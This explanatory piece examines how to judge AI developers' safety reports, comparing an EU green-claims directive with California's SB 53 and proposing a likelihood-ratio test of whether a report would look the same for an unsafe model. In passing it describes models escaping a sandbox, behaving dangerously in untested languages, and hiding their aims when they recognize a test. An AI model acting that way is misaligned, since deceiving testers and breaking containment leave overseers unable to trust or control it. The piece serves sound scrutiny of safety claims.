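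The directive also covers only what businesses tell consumers, according to European Outdoor Group's *EU publishes FAQ on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition*. An AI rule with the same limit might not cover a developer's system card for researchers and business customers.

One part of the directive, if applied to AI, would fill a gap in California's SB 53, which largely lets developers choose what to promise. The directive requires a company that advertises a future environmental target to publish a realistic plan with deadlines and resources, and to have an independent expert verify it. A similar rule for AI would require a developer that promised to contain its models during testing to state its deadline, staff and budget, and to name the outside expert who had checked the plan.

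### Would the report read the same if the model were unsafe?

Without waiting for a regulator, readers can ask how much more likely the developer would be to publish the same report if the model were safe than if it were unsafe. In the opening example, a safe model is three times as likely as an unsafe one to pass a test fixed in advance (0.9 / 0.3). When the developer can pick from five tests, a published pass is only 1.2 times as likely for a safe model. If the ratio is 1, the report gives no evidence of safety, however detailed it is.

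The check also works on claims without numbers. In December 2025, OpenAI published a list of defenses that a company with a weak sandbox could also have published, and OpenAI's own sandbox turned out not to contain its models. A company with a weak sandbox would have found it much harder to claim that outside experts had spent a month trying to break out and failed.

A safety report can be strong evidence against one danger and no evidence against another, so it helps to ask about a particular danger. A model that gives dangerous answers only in Swahili would have got the same 0.00 violation rate in xAI's tests in six other languages. A model that hides its aims whenever it recognizes a test would do well on tests of its behavior.

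The check takes almost no effort, but nobody knows the true probabilities, and no report could completely satisfy a determined skeptic, who can always imagine a model clever enough to pass every test. A developer can still make that suspicion less plausible by also testing earlier, weaker versions of the model and publishing the results, because a model that was still learning to deceive its testers would probably have made mistakes.
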